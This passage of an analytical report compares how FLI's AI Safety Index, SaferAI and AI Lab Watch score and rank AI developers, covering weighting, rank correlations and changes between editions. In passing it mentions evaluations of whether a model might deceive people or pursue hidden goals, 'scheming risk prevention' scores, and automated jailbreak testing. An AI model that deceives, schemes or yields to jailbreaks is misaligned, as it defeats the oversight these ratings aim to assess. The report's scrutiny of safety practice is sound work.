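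The order in the lower half is less secure. xAI came seventh in 2026, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It got an F for Current Harms, while both Chinese companies got a C-. Without that domain, xAI would score between 0.64 and 0.78, Z.ai between 0.66 and 0.72, and Alibaba Cloud between 0.64 and 0.70. These ranges cover every score consistent with each company's letter grade, so xAI might come fifth, sixth or seventh. Its low rank is due more to the harm its chatbot has done to people than to clearly worse performance in the other five domains.

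### Whether strength in one area should offset failure in another

Any weighted average lets a company make up for a bad score with a good one, at a rate set by the weights. On AI Lab Watch, Anthropic's 68% for safety research added as much to its total as raising its scheming prevention score from 3% to 48% would have. In FLI's index, Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing and D+ for Existential Safety average to a C+. The formula therefore lets openness make up for lacking a plan to control very capable AI, although nobody at FLI has argued that openness does so.

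Letting a high score offset a low one is most reasonable where protections overlap. A company that monitors its users closely, for example, may catch misuse that its mediocre filters miss. SaferAI's rule of taking the higher of two scores goes further by treating one route as a complete replacement for the other.

Many safety measures depend on the one before. A company cannot set a useful limit on a danger it has not looked for. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), another sheet with SaferAI's scores, gives xAI a July 2025 score of 57% for setting a risk tolerance, far above the other four companies it covers. The institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) gives xAI 5% for identifying risks, the lowest of the five. Averaging lets the higher score partly make up for the lower one, but in practice xAI's weak risk identification makes its risk tolerance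 less valuable.

Stelling and colleagues describe identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and developing protections against the gravest risks as possible foundations for the rest of risk management, and warn that gaps in these areas may limit how well everything else works. Their formula does not account for this dependence, so a company gets full credit for a threshold even if nothing shows that the threshold keeps risk below an acceptable level.

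The strictest alternative is to judge each company by its weakest area. This changes the leader in two of the three schemes and produces a tie in the third.

| Scheme | First by average | First by weakest area |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, July 2026 | Anthropic (2.66) | Anthropic and OpenAI (both D+) |
| SaferAI's paper | Anthropic (34%) | OpenAI (28%, against Anthropic's 21%) |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Anthropic (27%) | Google DeepMind (4%, against Anthropic's 3%) |

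The AI Lab Watch result also shows the main weakness of this approach. The whole ranking depends on one score per company, and that score may be the least reliable of all. The difference between 4% and 3% is one man's guess about areas where companies disclose very little. Such errors affect an average less, because a mistake in one category changes the total only in proportion to that category's weight.

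A milder option is to set a minimum standard in each domain. FLI could keep its averages but fail any company that gets an F in any domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would keep their grades. Meta would fall from a D+ to an F because of Existential Safety, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would also fail, so six of the nine companies would have an F. Requiring at least a C- in every domain would fail all nine.

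A minimum standard would change what companies have to do to improve. Under an average, a company can raise its score wherever that is easiest, for instance by publishing its system prompts or adding a committee to its framework. Under a minimum, Meta would keep its F until it did better on existential risk. But a company with no hope of reaching the minimum soon would get no credit in its overall grade for better testing or stronger whistleblower protection.

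The choice of minimum is also a judgement, and a single figure for every area would be unfair where some areas are harder than others. No company could currently reach 30% in all four of SaferAI's dimensions, even by copying the best provisions in any developer's framework, because the peer ceiling for risk analysis is only 28%. A minimum set at half the peer ceiling in each dimension would be achievable. On the main results, only Anthropic would pass, with OpenAI 2.5 points short on governance. OpenAI would fail even though its lowest dimension score is higher than that of any of the other eleven companies, which suggests that a minimum standard would not remove the arbitrariness of weights.

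A geometric mean is a compromise between averaging and taking the minimum. For SaferAI, it would mean multiplying the four dimension scores and taking the fourth root, so companies with uneven scores would lose ground to those with even scores. OpenAI would come first with 33.0% to Anthropic's 32.4%, and Meta would stay ahead of Google DeepMind. But on AI Lab Watch, a single zero would reduce a company's total to zero, and five of the seven companies had at least one. A zero there often meant only that Stein-Perlman had found nothing to credit, so a geometric mean would penalize companies for silence far more harshly than he did.

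A rating scheme aimed at catastrophic risk has strong reason not to let high scores in some areas freely offset low scores in others, because an attacker or a misbehaving model needs only one weakness to exploit. But the evidence in the weakest areas is too limited to base a whole ranking on. The best available remedy is to print each company's lowest area score beside its total, since readers are less likely to mistake a C+ for a pass in every area if they see a D+ next to it. All three raters already publish the information needed to do this.

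## Why the same developers rank differently

In July 2025, all three raters had scores for five of the same companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI published theirs on 17 July, and AI Lab Watch's were up to date as of 13 July, so timing explains little of the difference between their rankings. The scores below come from FLI's report, TIME's coverage of SaferAI's ratings, and AI Lab Watch.

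| Company | FLI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1st) | 35% (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4th) | 18% (5th) | 3% (5th) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5th) | 22% (3rd) | 5% (4th) |

Among the five companies, the three raters agree on the order of seven of the ten possible pairs. They disagree on the other three. Only SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, only AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, and only FLI put xAI ahead of Meta.

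### How closely the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is identical, -1 if one ranking reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, take the difference between each company's two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. For n companies:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1))

FLI and SaferAI agreed on the ranks of Anthropic and OpenAI. They differed by one place each on Google DeepMind and xAI, and by two on Meta. The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so the rank correlation across the five developers is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

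| Raters | Sum of squares | Correlation | Chance that a random order would agree at least as well | Correlation without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI and SaferAI | 6 | 0.7 | 12% | 0.4 |
| FLI and AI Lab Watch | 4 | 0.8 | 7% | 0.6 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.7 | 12% | 0.4 |

With only five companies, correlations this high could arise by chance, because 14 of the 120 possible orders would match a given ranking at 0.7 or better. None of the three correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level. Much of the agreement also comes from Anthropic's first place.

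Small changes in the rankings also shift the correlations a lot, so the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 means very little. If SaferAI had put Google DeepMind just ahead of Meta instead of two points behind, both of its correlations would have been 0.9. Including DeepSeek, which FLI and AI Lab Watch both graded last, raises their correlation from 0.8 to 0.89, although it adds no information about how the other companies compare.

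The correlation also doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between scores. SaferAI had two leaders, with OpenAI 11 points ahead of Meta, while Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI were within four points of each other. AI Lab Watch had three leaders, and OpenAI, in third place, was 12 points ahead of Meta. FLI's scores were more evenly spread, but it also put Google DeepMind closer to OpenAI than to xAI. The most important difference between the ratings is therefore whether they place Google DeepMind with the leaders.

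### Google DeepMind and Meta

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's July ratings came from risk modelling. The Future of Life Institute's copy of those ratings gives Meta 33% for risk identification and Google DeepMind 17%. Within that category, Google DeepMind scored slightly higher on known risks, and both companies scored zero for looking for unknown ones. For risk modelling, the published figures imply about 70% for Meta and 25% for Google DeepMind. That gap accounted for about 4.5 points in the total, more than twice Meta's overall lead.

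Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's one-point lead in their later paper partly to its more explicit risk modelling. Meta's framework also commits the company to designing new tests when experts identify new threats. Meta got 75% for how it adds new risks to its risk models, while nine of the twelve companies got 10% or less. Google DeepMind, by contrast, lists safeguards that it "may include" once a model becomes dangerous enough, and says only that it aims to tell governments about certain dangerous models.

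Stelling and colleagues quote "may be updated if deemed necessary" as an example of discretionary wording, yet the same phrase is their reason for giving Google DeepMind 75% for monitoring whether its safeguards still work, the highest score on that criterion. The general explanation may still be right, but they did not penalise discretionary wording as consistently as it suggests.

SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, gave TIME a similar explanation, saying that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. He also called the company's release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure". By then SaferAI was assessing only frameworks, so only his first point can explain the score.

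Google DeepMind replied that the reports did not consider all of its safety efforts or all industry benchmarks. This is a fair description of SaferAI's rating, which leaves out both by design. The objection is weaker against FLI, which considered the company's research and several benchmarks and still gave it a C-.

The July 2025 report by the Future of Life Institute gives numerical scores for each domain.

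| FLI domain, July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Current Harms | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Safety Frameworks | 2.15 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Existential Safety | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Governance and Accountability | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| Information Sharing | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
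| Average | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 1.23 | 1.06 |

(The figures also confirm that FLI rounded its letter grades down that year. DeepSeek, the one apparent exception, got a D for Current Harms in the summary table but a D-, with a score of 0.85, in the detailed results.)

Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta in five of FLI's domains and tied with it on Safety Frameworks. Almost half of its lead came from Information Sharing, where Meta lost marks because its leaders publicly played down extreme risks. Another fifth came from Risk Assessment. Meta reported testing whether Llama 4 could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, but gave no numerical results. Google DeepMind published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including comparisons with other models and 50 new cybersecurity challenges.

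Stein-Perlman likewise saw that Meta had written more about how a catastrophe might happen, while Google DeepMind had published more about whether its current models could help cause one. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 29% for risk assessment and Meta 1%, which accounts for 7.6 points of the 16-point gap between their overall scores. SaferAI gives credit only for what a company writes in its framework, so it ranks Meta above Google DeepMind.

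### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI Lab Watch was alone in ranking Google DeepMind above OpenAI. Multiplying each difference in score by the category's weight shows how this happened.

| AI Lab Watch category | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Effect on Google DeepMind's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting safety research | 56% | 37% | +2.66 |
| Planning | 26% | 0% | +1.56 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 8% | 2% | +1.26 |
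| Preparation for extreme security | 5% | 0% | +0.60 |
| Misuse prevention | 4% | 5% | −0.12 |
| Risk assessment | 29% | 32% | −0.81 |
| Risk information sharing | 13% | 32% | −1.52 |
| Total | 21% | 17% | +3.63 |

Google DeepMind led on research and on preparing for more dangerous models, while OpenAI did better at testing its models and telling others about risks. Research contributed the most.

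FLI's reviewers partly agreed with Stein-Perlman, scoring Google DeepMind above OpenAI on Existential Safety (0.77 to 0.67). One called Google DeepMind's safety documentation "well thought out". Another thought OpenAI had become less focused on safety and had lost most of its safety researchers. But Existential Safety made up only a sixth of FLI's total score, while the four categories in which Google DeepMind led made up 53% of AI Lab Watch's.

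OpenAI made up the difference in other parts of FLI's index. Its largest advantage was in governance, where it scored 1.7 to Google DeepMind's 1.0. OpenAI was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy, although it did so only after the press revealed severe restrictions on what former staff could say about the company. Reviewers marked both companies down for lobbying against AI safety laws, and also marked Google DeepMind down for past retaliation against employees.

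Governance mattered even more in SaferAI's ratings. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the July scores, OpenAI got 38% for governance and Google DeepMind got 16%. This difference accounted for 5.5 of the 13 points separating their overall scores. Stelling and colleagues later gave OpenAI 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, and 90% for a board committee that can reverse the leaders' decisions. AI Lab Watch had no governance category by then, so neither body could directly raise OpenAI's score there.

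A reader can accept most of what all three raters reported about OpenAI and Google DeepMind and still rank either one ahead of the other. Someone who thinks companies need strong internal checks would put OpenAI ahead, while someone more interested in research on keeping future models under control has reason to prefer Google DeepMind.

### xAI and Meta

FLI's ranking of xAI above Meta is the hardest to defend. Meta scored higher in three of FLI's six domains and tied in another, but xAI's lead in the other two, Information Sharing and Governance & Accountability, was large enough to put it ahead overall.

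The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave several reasons for rating xAI and Meta differently. xAI published its system prompts, the instructions that steer its chatbot, and answered FLI's survey, while Meta did neither. xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, supported California's SB 1047, whereas Meta lobbied against AI safety laws. xAI had also registered as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit, but FLI saw no sign that this had yet improved its safety governance.

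These are reasonable grounds for calling xAI more open than Meta. But xAI got 0 for Risk Assessment because it had reported no dangerous capability evaluations for Grok 3, its main model at the time. FLI finished grading before taking account of Grok 4, which xAI released in July without a model card, though the missing card could not have lowered the Risk Assessment score any further.

Stein-Perlman also considered xAI more open than Meta, giving xAI 28% and Meta 0% for sharing information about risks. But that category made up only 8% of his total, so it gave xAI a 2.2-point advantage, while published safety research gave Meta a 3.9-point advantage. FLI counts safety research too, but as one of four indicators under Existential Safety, where the two companies scored almost the same. Meta's small lead in that domain added less than 0.02 to its overall score.

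SaferAI put Meta four points ahead of xAI for a different reason. In July it gave Meta 33% for risk identification and xAI only 5%, a difference worth seven points in the total. xAI's better governance score reduced the gap by two points. xAI then had only a draft framework, which it replaced in August.

In SaferAI's later paper, Meta and xAI score almost the same on risk identification and governance, and Meta leads mainly because it scores 20% for risk treatment, against xAI's 5%. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI claimed to have "appropriate information security standards" without describing them. SaferAI's earlier rating also put Meta ahead, but for a different main reason.

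### Microsoft's 18% and 3%

Microsoft scored 18% in SaferAI's paper but only 3% on AI Lab Watch. FLI does not grade the company. The gap mainly reflects how readily the two raters give credit, although it looks like the largest disagreement among the ratings.

Six companies appear in both ratings. Microsoft comes fifth of the six in SaferAI's paper and sixth on AI Lab Watch, where its score is 2.85% and xAI's is 2.93% when recalculated from the category scores. Microsoft's rank is therefore nearly the same in both, even though one rating gives it six times the score.

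The gap in score is clearest where both raters looked at similar subjects:

| Subject | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 49% for security measures tied to model capabilities | 0% for preparing to withstand the most capable attackers |
| Sharing information | 64% for commitments to share test results | 0% for sharing information about risks |
| Testing | 75% for matching tests to what real attackers could do | 1% for risk assessment as a whole |

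In its framework, Microsoft promises to publish information about its models' capabilities and limitations, and to test them again at least every six months. It also names senior executives as responsible for particular risks and includes the policy in its internal audits, a criterion on which it scored highest of the twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues could give credit for all of this based on the framework alone. Stein-Perlman wanted public evidence of what companies were doing. He gave Microsoft little credit, about three quarters of it for safety research.

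The two scores are also months apart and based on different standards, so both could be right. Microsoft could have a good policy but little published evidence that the company follows it.

### Whether the ratings contradict one another

SaferAI's paper says that its ratings, FLI's index and AI Lab Watch "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different aspects of safety. This is mostly right, because Meta can describe threats well but publish little about its tests, and OpenAI can have stronger governance than Google DeepMind but do less research.

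Differences in what the raters cover do not explain every disagreement, because FLI also judges safety frameworks. In July 2025 its reviewers had SaferAI's analysis of the same documents, yet they gave Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta 1.5 each, while SaferAI scored them 20%, 18% and 22% respectively. FLI attributed the differences to the reviewers' own weightings. One reviewer put more weight on protections and governance, arguing that understanding risks well was "kind of moot" if nobody had the power to act.

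SaferAI's July scores support that explanation. Meta's advantage came entirely from risk identification, and without that dimension it would rank below both Google DeepMind and xAI. In this case the raters were judging the same thing but disagreed about what makes a framework good, so readers who want to know which company has the better framework have to choose between the two assessments.

The reviewers' grades diverged further from SaferAI's ranking in 2026, when they gave Google DeepMind a C for its framework and Meta a C-. They praised Meta's threat modelling but thought it inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They also criticised Meta for keeping some thresholds secret and for giving its board no power over releases. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, which may explain part of the change.

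### The order in 2026

FLI no longer ranks xAI above Meta. In December 2025 it ranked xAI fourth, with a score of 1.17, and Meta sixth, with 1.10. By July 2026 Meta had risen to fourth with 1.32 and xAI had fallen to seventh with 0.65.

xAI's decline accounts for more of this than Meta's improvement does. Meta gained 0.22 points and xAI lost 0.52. Z.ai and the other companies around them also fell, so Meta would have finished fourth in 2026 even with its December score.

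xAI had kept its lead in December largely because of Information Sharing, where it got a C and Meta a D-. In 2026 it dropped to a D, while Meta rose to a D+. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that xAI's framework gave nobody clear authority to make decisions and had no body to advise or oversee them. They therefore considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Meta had carried out more tests, both internally and with outsiders, and had begun to engage with the most extreme risks. Reviewers still criticised it for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

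For the five companies in the July 2025 comparison, FLI's latest order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This order has a correlation of 0.9 with both the order in SaferAI's paper and AI Lab Watch's order of July 2025. These correlations don't necessarily mean that the raters' methods have become more alike, because FLI graded evidence from as late as June 2026, after xAI's conduct had attracted much more criticism, while the other two orders rest on evidence from 2025. SaferAI's order may also have changed with its July 2026 update.

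Two of the original disagreements remain in these scores. SaferAI's paper ranks Meta narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, and AI Lab Watch ranks Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI.

### What agreement on Anthropic's first place is worth

If three raters each picked a winner at random from five companies, all three would agree 1 time in 25. But this applies only if the raters work independently, and FLI borrows from the other two.

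The Future of Life Institute borrowed more from SaferAI in 2025 than it does now, because that year it used SaferAI's assessment of the frameworks as well as its indicators. If SaferAI misread Anthropic's framework, or Stein-Perlman's list of safety research missed a rival's work, the mistake could therefore affect two rankings.

Anthropic still comes first in FLI's July 2025 numerical scores without the two domains that contain borrowed material, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, so that material cannot explain why FLI put Anthropic first. On the remaining four domains (Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing), Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grows from 0.54 to 0.70. The other companies also stay in the same order, so FLI's correlations with SaferAI and AI Lab Watch do not change.

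The raters also had different reasons for ranking Anthropic first. About 60% of its lead over OpenAI in FLI's index came from governance, where reviewers praised the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company's support for some regulation. In SaferAI's ratings, governance gave Anthropic a 2.5-point advantage over OpenAI, more than its total lead of two points. AI Lab Watch had no governance category, and Anthropic's lead over second-placed Google DeepMind came mostly from tests for dangerous capabilities. The raters' agreement is better evidence than it would be if all three had rewarded the same strength.

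All three raters depend heavily on what Anthropic discloses about itself. In July 2025 FLI's evidence on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 included more than ten evaluations for biological and chemical risks and a 30-page assessment of whether the model might deceive people or pursue hidden goals. If Anthropic describes its work more fully than its rivals do, FLI and AI Lab Watch could both overestimate its lead in testing. SaferAI could likewise overestimate its lead in governance if Anthropic does less than it promises. Adding more raters who read the same documents would not correct these errors.

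The raters may also share assumptions that favour Anthropic. All three consider catastrophic risks from AI serious, and FLI's reviewers gave Anthropic credit for warning policymakers and the public about them. SaferAI's criteria draw partly on practices that AI companies had already adopted, and Anthropic published one of the first safety frameworks. A rater who thought catastrophic risks were exaggerated, or that safety frameworks did little good, might rank another developer first.

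The agreement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic had made and documented more safety efforts than the other four companies by mid-2025. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's models were safer to release. Ranking first also does not mean that Anthropic did well, since TIME reported that SaferAI rated no company, including Anthropic, above "weak".

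## Whether scores can be compared from one edition to the next

A score can change between editions because the company changed, the rater changed its method, or different people did the grading. Meta's rise and xAI's fall in FLI's 2026 edition may therefore not be due only to changes at the companies. Ranks are even harder to compare because they also depend on the other companies. Between July and December 2025, Meta's score rose by 0.04, but its rank fell from fifth of seven to sixth of eight because Z.ai overtook it.

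### What FLI changed between editions

| Edition | Indicators | Reviewers | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | 7 | 6 |
| July 2025 | 33 | 6 | 7 |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 37 | 7 | 9 |

The 2024 edition is the hardest to compare with the others, since it had nine more indicators than its successor and a longer company survey. Six companies have appeared in all four editions, including Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. Their scores since July 2025 are:

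| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |

The Future of Life Institute says it keeps its indicators "largely stable" so that readers can follow each company over time. This is fair for the latest edition, which kept all 35 of December's indicators and added two. Earlier changes were larger. The institute's December report says it kept 32 of 34 indicators, but the July 2025 edition had only 33. Comparing the two lists shows that 31 carried over and four were new.

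FLI dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, one from the UK's AI Security Institute and one from Cisco, because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. DeepSeek's score for Current Harms then rose from 0.85 to 1.67, probably in part because FLI had removed a test on which DeepSeek did badly. Cisco had tested how easily automated attacks could get past a model's safeguards, and in July FLI had told DeepSeek to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability".

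OpenAI's score in the same domain fell from 3.0 to 1.77. A change in the company's record is a plausible cause here, because in December FLI advised OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides and psychosis among users and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims. The switch of benchmarks may also have contributed, and the published scores do not separate the two effects.

FLI also moved its indicator on lobbying from Governance and Accountability to Information Sharing. In July 2025 reviewers had praised Anthropic and xAI for supporting regulation and criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing it. Once lobbying no longer counted towards governance, one would expect the first two companies to lose points there and the other three to gain some, which is what happened:

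| Company | Governance, July 2025 | Governance, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.7 | 2.82 |
| xAI | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 2.54 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 1.80 |
| Meta | 0.85 | 1.28 |

The move cannot explain all of this, since Google DeepMind had also told FLI more about its whistleblowing policy and OpenAI had become a public benefit corporation. But someone reading only the scores might conclude that Anthropic's governance had deteriorated sharply in five months. If reviewers weight indicators evenly, the move also cut lobbying's share of the total from 3.3% to 1.7%, because Information Sharing has more indicators.

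### Who sat on the panel

Four of FLI's reviewers (Russell, Krueger, Maharaj and Revanur) have served on every panel. Yoshua Bengio left after 2024 because he lacked time, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh paused her work because of a family emergency. Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined in July 2025, followed by Li and Zeng in December. For 2026, FLI added Trager and described the panel as "largely unchanged". The 2026 list no longer includes Hadfield-Menell or Jessica Newman, who both graded the previous edition.

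One or two new graders can change a domain's score a lot if few people grade it. Judging by the decimals in FLI's July 2025 scores, two people probably graded most domains in that edition. Individual grades have one decimal place, so the average of two grades is always a multiple of 0.05. Every domain score for the five American and British companies fits that pattern except those for Existential Safety, which look like averages of three grades.

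In December 2025 FLI required at least three reviewers per domain. The Current Harms scores are consistent with three reviewers but not with four or five, while the governance scores are consistent with five. The minimum improved the method, but it means the July 2025 scores depend more on individual reviewers than the December scores do.

The clearest sign that grading standards shifted is that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's governance grades fell from D to F. In December, FLI reported that neither company disclosed any whistleblowing policy, and they scored 1.08 and 1.14 respectively. In July 2026, they still had no published policy and no reported incidents. Since this domain mostly concerns whistleblowing, a change in the graders or their standards is a more likely explanation for the drop than anything the companies did.

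xAI's governance grade also fell from a D to an F, but for xAI there is another possible cause. In 2025 it had described its whistleblowing arrangements in FLI's survey, including who oversaw them and how they protected staff from retaliation. In 2026 it did not answer. It may have the same arrangements as before, but reviewers had less reason to give it credit. That is a change in what the company disclosed, and perhaps in nothing else.

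### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025 and 2.28 in July 2026. Because FLI rounds down and a C+ starts at 2.3, this fall of 0.03 lowered the company's grade from a C+ to a C. If one reviewer in a domain with three reviewers had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C, its overall score would have been about 0.04 higher and it would have kept its C+.

FLI put a downward arrow beside OpenAI's grade but not beside those of Google DeepMind, whose score fell by 0.07, or Alibaba Cloud, whose score fell by 0.11, because their letter grades stayed the same. Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions lost points, and the median change was a fall of 0.09, so OpenAI's score fell less than most. FLI's web page for the 2026 edition describes a simpler scale with whole letters only, on which OpenAI would have a C in both editions.

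The overall score changed little, but some domain scores changed much more. FLI published numerical domain scores in December but only letter grades in July, so the July scores below are ranges.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 3.00 (B) | 2.3 to 2.7 (C+) | Down |
| Current Harms | 1.77 (C-) | 2.0 to 2.3 (C) | Up |
| Safety Frameworks | 2.55 (C+) | 2.3 to 2.7 (C+) | Unclear |
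| Existential Safety | 1.00 (D) | 1.3 to 1.7 (D+) | Up |
| Governance and Accountability | 2.54 (C+) | 2.0 to 2.3 (C) | Down |
| Information Sharing | 3.00 (B) | 2.7 to 3.0 (B-) | Down |

The two new indicators belong to Current Harms, where OpenAI improved, so they are unlikely to have caused its overall fall. Risk Assessment kept the same six indicators, but FLI changed the evidence by adding survey questions about companies' ties to their outside testers. Reviewers then criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for paying their testers, though OpenAI may already have been doing so before the survey asked about it.

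OpenAI took the lead in Risk Assessment even though its score there fell by at least 0.3. Anthropic's score fell further, from 3.18 to below 2.7.

So readers can learn almost nothing about OpenAI's conduct from the drop in its letter grade. The changes in its domain scores are large enough to be worth investigating, but a reader would have to go through the evidence for both editions to find out what caused them.

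### SaferAI's new scale and narrower evidence

SaferAI gave Anthropic 2.2 out of 5 in October 2024 and 35% in July 2025. If 2.2 out of 5 is equivalent to 44%, Anthropic's score fell by nine percentage points. Google DeepMind's score also fell, and OpenAI overtook it for second place.

Neither fall is good evidence that the company got worse, because SaferAI had stopped counting system cards and research papers, which both companies publish in quantity. SaferAI had also started grading governance. Without that, Anthropic would have scored only 29% in SaferAI's later paper, so the newer method was stricter than the headline scores suggest. xAI's rise from 0 to 18% is easier to interpret, because in February 2025 xAI published a draft framework that SaferAI could grade.

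Stelling and colleagues say they now keep their method fixed so that readers can track each company over time. The two sets of scores from 2025 allow a rough check of the method's consistency. Anthropic went from 35% to 34% and Meta from 22% to 21%, though neither updated its framework during the analysis. Changes of about a percentage point may therefore reflect revised judgments or rounding. Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, published new versions of their frameworks, which let SaferAI compare the old and new wording under the same criteria.

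### The commitments that two companies weakened

xAI replaced its draft framework in August 2025. The draft had committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the final version says only that xAI "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that xAI may do so. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, external audit, escalation procedures and information sharing.

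Google DeepMind made less obvious changes when it moved from version 2.0 of its framework to version 3.0:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Listed sources such as misuse incidents and continued testing | Refers generally to "post-market monitoring" |
| Updating the safety argument for a model | Will happen | May happen "if deemed necessary" |
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
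| Competitors | No provision | Can consider how much risk a model adds to that from competitors |
| Governance | Named three internal bodies | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

These changes lowered Google DeepMind's scores for monitoring its safeguards, defining thresholds, stating a risk tolerance and having bodies that advise and challenge management. Stelling and colleagues do not print the old scores beside the new ones, but they use a seven-step scale, which limits what the old scores could have been. Google DeepMind now scores 75% for monitoring its safeguards, so its earlier score must have been 90% or 100%. It now scores 10% for stating a risk tolerance in words, so its earlier score must have been at least 25%.

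Google DeepMind's total nevertheless stayed at 20%. Its governance score fell from 16% in July 2025 to 11% in the paper, but its risk identification score rose from 17% to 22%, and the two changes cancel out because the scores are weighted equally. Version 3.0 had also added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, so the company was promising to watch for more dangers while saying less about who would decide how to respond. Similarly, xAI's total fell by only two points because its risk identification score rose from 5% to 22%, which offset most of its losses elsewhere.

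A company may weaken its wording for innocent reasons, such as learning that a threshold was badly chosen or simplifying its public policy while tightening its internal rules. Stelling and colleagues say outsiders cannot easily distinguish such changes from a retreat on safety, because these two companies did not publish change logs with their reasons. They contrast this with Anthropic, which explained at length why it gave up its unilateral commitment to pause.

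The problem is worst when a change comes close to an important release. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills, and the final framework a month later omitted the thresholds. xAI might have had technical reasons for this, but without an explanation it looks as though the company removed a limit that its own model had exceeded.

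A change log would help, although it would record only the reasons a company chose to give, and outsiders would still need to judge whether they were good. Outsiders could at least check a specific claim, such as that a threshold had proved impossible to measure, against the company's published test results.

### AI Lab Watch before and after its rewrite

Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch scores cannot be compared over time. Even on the old scorecard, Anthropic's rise from 45 to 48 reflected new information, not a change in conduct. Stein-Perlman rewrote the site from scratch in May 2025, and by July Anthropic's score was 27% (Stein-Perlman, 2025), lower because the categories and requirements were new. Scores could still change after the rewrite without a new edition to mark the date. Google DeepMind's was 21% in July 2025, but Stelling and colleagues later cited it as 20%.

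### How to make a trend readable

The most direct way to make editions comparable is to rescore old documents under the current method. SaferAI has come closest by applying the same criteria to both versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. It could publish complete scores for both versions side by side, and do the same for older policies. For example, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. No current framework scores above 10% for identifying unknown risks, so rescoring the old one would show what OpenAI has since dropped.

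Rescoring would be harder for FLI, whose reviewers would have to reread hundreds of pages of old evidence. It would be easier to compare only the grades of people who judged the same domain in both editions. Six of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also served in December, and FLI already has their individual grades. It could publish the average change in these grades without revealing who gave which grade. This would remove the effect of new panel members, though returning reviewers may have become stricter.

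FLI could also report a separate score for a fixed core of indicators. It has used the same 31 indicators in every edition since July 2025, but its reviewers grade whole domains, so nobody can calculate a score for those 31 alone. The nearest substitute is the average grade across the three domains whose indicators have not changed since then: Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety.

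| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.88 | 2.35 | 2.10 to 2.47 |
| OpenAI | 1.62 | 2.18 | 1.97 to 2.37 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.36 | 2.09 | 1.77 to 2.10 |
| Meta | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.00 to 1.47 |
| xAI | 0.58 | 1.03 | 0.57 to 1.00 |

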